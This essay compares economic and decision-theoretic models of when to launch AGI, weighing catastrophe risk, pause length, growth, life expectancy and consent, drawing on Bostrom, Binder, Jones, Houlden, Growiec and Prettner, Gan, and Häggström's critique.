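In Bostrom's model of safety tests, the developer doesn't know at first which of seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, the system has. All seven are equally likely, and their average is 50%. If the system passed a test at the start, the average would fall to about 20%, and a second pass would lower it to 12%. If it failed the first test, the average would rise to 80%. The developer should launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures.

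The advice to pause late depends on being able to stop at the right moment. A developer only a few months ahead of its rivals could not pause for 16 months without help from governments. A pause before release would also come too late if a system could escape human control while researchers were still testing it.

### Counting later generations

Bostrom leaves out people who have not yet been born. Damon Binder's 2021 model, which he cites, asks instead when to launch in order to give humanity the best chance of reaching a good future. Ordinary deaths don't matter in it, because the next generation replaces the people who die. Only the risk of extinction from other causes counts against waiting. If that background risk is b a year, the chance of success is

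e^(−bt) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

The chance of surviving both risks is highest if people launch AGI when the risk from AI has fallen to b/(b + r), where b is the annual background risk and r is the rate at which AI risk falls. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and AI risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch at a risk of about 0.9%, compared with 19% in the other model. Reaching that level takes 38 years if AI risk starts at 50%, 29 years if it starts at 20%, and about 16 years even if it starts at 5%.

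Most of the disagreement between the two models is therefore about the yearly loss from waiting. That loss is 2.5% if only people now alive count and perhaps 0.1% if humanity's survival is what matters. As long as the background risk never falls to zero, someone who follows Binder's model should launch eventually, because waiting forever would make extinction certain.

A government could face a much higher yearly risk of destruction than humanity does. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch AGI once the risk of catastrophe from launching fell to about 9%. A new safety technique that lowered that risk from 15% to 8% could then lead the government to launch when humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

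### When a pause might become permanent

Neither model includes the possibility that a pause never ends. The following calculation, which is an extension of both models and appears in neither, adds a chance s each year that a pause becomes permanent. In Bostrom's model, people who lose the option of launching still live out their remaining 40 years on average. The best delay becomes

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + s + r)/((1 − m1/m0)(m0 + s))]

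Binder's model adds s to the background risk if a future without AGI counts as a complete loss. The table starts from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent | Delay if only living people count | Risk at launch | Delay if humanity's future counts | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 19% | 37.7 years | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 8.0 | 22% | 21.1 | 5% |
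| 1% | 6.9 | 24% | 15.8 | 9% |
| 5% | 2.0 | 40% | 4.1 | 33% |

A small chance of a permanent pause matters much more to someone who cares about the distant future. A 1% chance per year cuts the shorter delay by two and a half years and the longer one by 22 years. This is the best argument for haste on the impersonal view, and it depends on treating a world without AGI as almost worthless. Someone who thinks such a world could be good for a very long time should use a smaller s.

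The right value of s depends on the kind of pause. For a pause by one company, s is close to zero. If a strict worldwide ban had a 5% chance of becoming permanent over its first ten years, s would be about 0.5% per year. However, for people alive today, a pause that outlasts them is permanent, even if a later generation ends it, so s should be somewhat higher in the second column than in the fourth.

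### How much growth is worth

Economists usually ask how much risk people should accept to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has some chance of ending humanity each year it runs. People can stop it at any time and keep the gains.

The decision depends on how people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption at $40,000, a ratio of about six. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The growth is worth 10%, so people should run it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so they should never switch it on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but the example shows how sensitive the answer is to the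 level of risk.

The answer also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Doubling consumption halves the value of an extra pound when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. The higher γ is, the sooner a year of life becomes too valuable to risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

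In a second model, people take the whole risk once and then keep the AI forever. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking when the alternative is a world in which the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes people infinitely rich | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
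| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve anyone's life. Longer lives justify a far larger risk. This explains much of the disagreement between economists who would accept only a small risk and Bostrom, whose case rests almost entirely on life expectancy. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on what AGI would do for medicine.

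Jones also finds that giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of catastrophe. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation lives longer too.

### Adding a pause to the economic model

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends this model by assuming that the economy grows by 2% a year even without AI and that a pause can make the AI safer. Ordinary growth makes the gamble less attractive. With γ close to 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

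Houlden then considers a six-month pause before switching on an AI that raises growth to 30%. If the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95%, it improves welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.3% more valuable, while in some other cases it makes it about 0.4% less valuable.

A pause helps least when people are most cautious, probably because cautious people would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so a pause removes little danger. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause and originally found that it was often zero. An August 2025 update reported an error in the code for those results. With the corrected code, pausing is best in more cases than the original version showed.

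### A tolerable risk of one in 100,000

The 2025 paper *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a far stricter conclusion. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that raises growth to 30% a year but may kill everyone at the start. With a discount rate of 3%, the largest acceptable risk is about 45% when γ is 1 but about 0.001% when γ is 2.

The second figure depends heavily on people's initial consumption. The published results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption they need to survive. When γ is 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones values it at six times. Putting his value of six into the same formula raises the acceptable risk to about 8%, which is still cautious but much more believable and close to his own results.

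Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people would pay for safety. Even with γ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of extinction. That is a large share, but in an economy growing by 30% a year, they would be back at their old standard of living within about seven years. The exact percentage isn't very meaningful, but its size supports the paper's conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

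### Safety research without a long delay

In all the models that include waiting, safety depends on how much time passes, but real developers can choose how much of their computing power to spend on safety research. In a scenario by Gan, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A laboratory can instead spend its computing power on safety for a year before following its original development plan. Its supply of chips quadruples in that year, so the plan then takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This would reduce the risk to 8%, even if safety research were considerably less productive than expected.

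A laboratory could also reduce the danger without any delay by shifting computing power from its customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that this could lower a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%, and that customers would lose about two months' worth of service. The shift works best if the laboratory does most of the safety work early, because the results then protect every later model.

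The best length of delay depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. For an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom's formula would give a delay of about 17 months if research halved the risk every 2.9 months, the fastest rate in Gan's scenario. If halving the risk took 29 months, the delay would be six and a half years.

### If success does not bring very long lives

Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative estimate of life expectancy after a successful launch, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. Once the estimate is large, its exact value hardly affects how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Even if people never died after a successful launch, the highest risk at which they should launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

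Waiting matters much more if success adds only a little to people's lives. The gain could be small because an aligned superintelligence might fail to stop ageing, or its owners might keep the treatments for themselves. If people could expect 60 more years of life instead of 40, they should wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%. That would take 11 years if the risk started at 20%, and almost 20 years if it started at 50%.

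Some people think that people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from living longer. On this view, the delay should be much longer, because a launch could deprive the young of a normal life and would do little for the old. Bostrom replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. His reply is convincing, but it assumes that the treatments work.

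### Häggström's criticism

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. He finds it strange that a founder of longtermism counts only people alive today. Bostrom's paper leaves future generations for later work, so Häggström expects Bostrom to disown any reckless conclusion as the result of just one moral view. He compares this to a "motte-and-bailey", the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

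Bostrom does state the paper's limits. The subtitle includes "existing people", and he writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies, and governments tend to put living citizens first. But the surgery comparison and the slogan about harbours are easy to quote without the assumptions behind them, so it is reasonable for Häggström to worry about how politicians might use the paper.

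He also objects that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice under the models, even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. These cases show what follows if waiting barely reduces the risk, and aren't forecasts.

Leaving out later generations is the more serious problem, because even a small concern for them changes the result. In the basic model with a 50% risk, if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Many people care what happens after their deaths, if only to their grandchildren. Bostrom answers that young people also want their parents to live. This addresses feelings among people now alive, but not a wish for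 humanity to continue.

### Gambling with other people's lives

In Bostrom's models, the risk can also be read as the share of people a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years would have the same value as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anyone would consider the first a monstrous crime, yet the second seems worse, because the first would leave survivors who could rebuild. Jones acknowledges a similar difficulty in his model, which treats the death of a tenth of the population as equal to a 10% chance of extinction.

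The 97% limit marks only the point at which launching stops raising average life expectancy, and Bostrom calls limits of this kind "acceptable" AI risk. But his later models, which allow for caution and the option of waiting, give a much lower figure. Choosing people to kill is also morally different from allowing a technology that might go wrong, though the difference gives little comfort to those who would die. The average still hides who takes the risk for whose benefit. A dying billionaire and a healthy child in a poor country would face the same chance of death at launch, but the child would have far more to lose.

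Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. Surgeons ask their patients before operating, but a company that launched superintelligence would be imposing the risk on eight billion people. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, which Häggström takes as a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

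People who die during a pause never consented to it either, but most people think that imposing a deadly risk on others requires their permission, while declining to develop a dangerous cure does not. A vote would also provide information about how much people value extra centuries of life, which modelers now have to guess. Häggström suspects that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.
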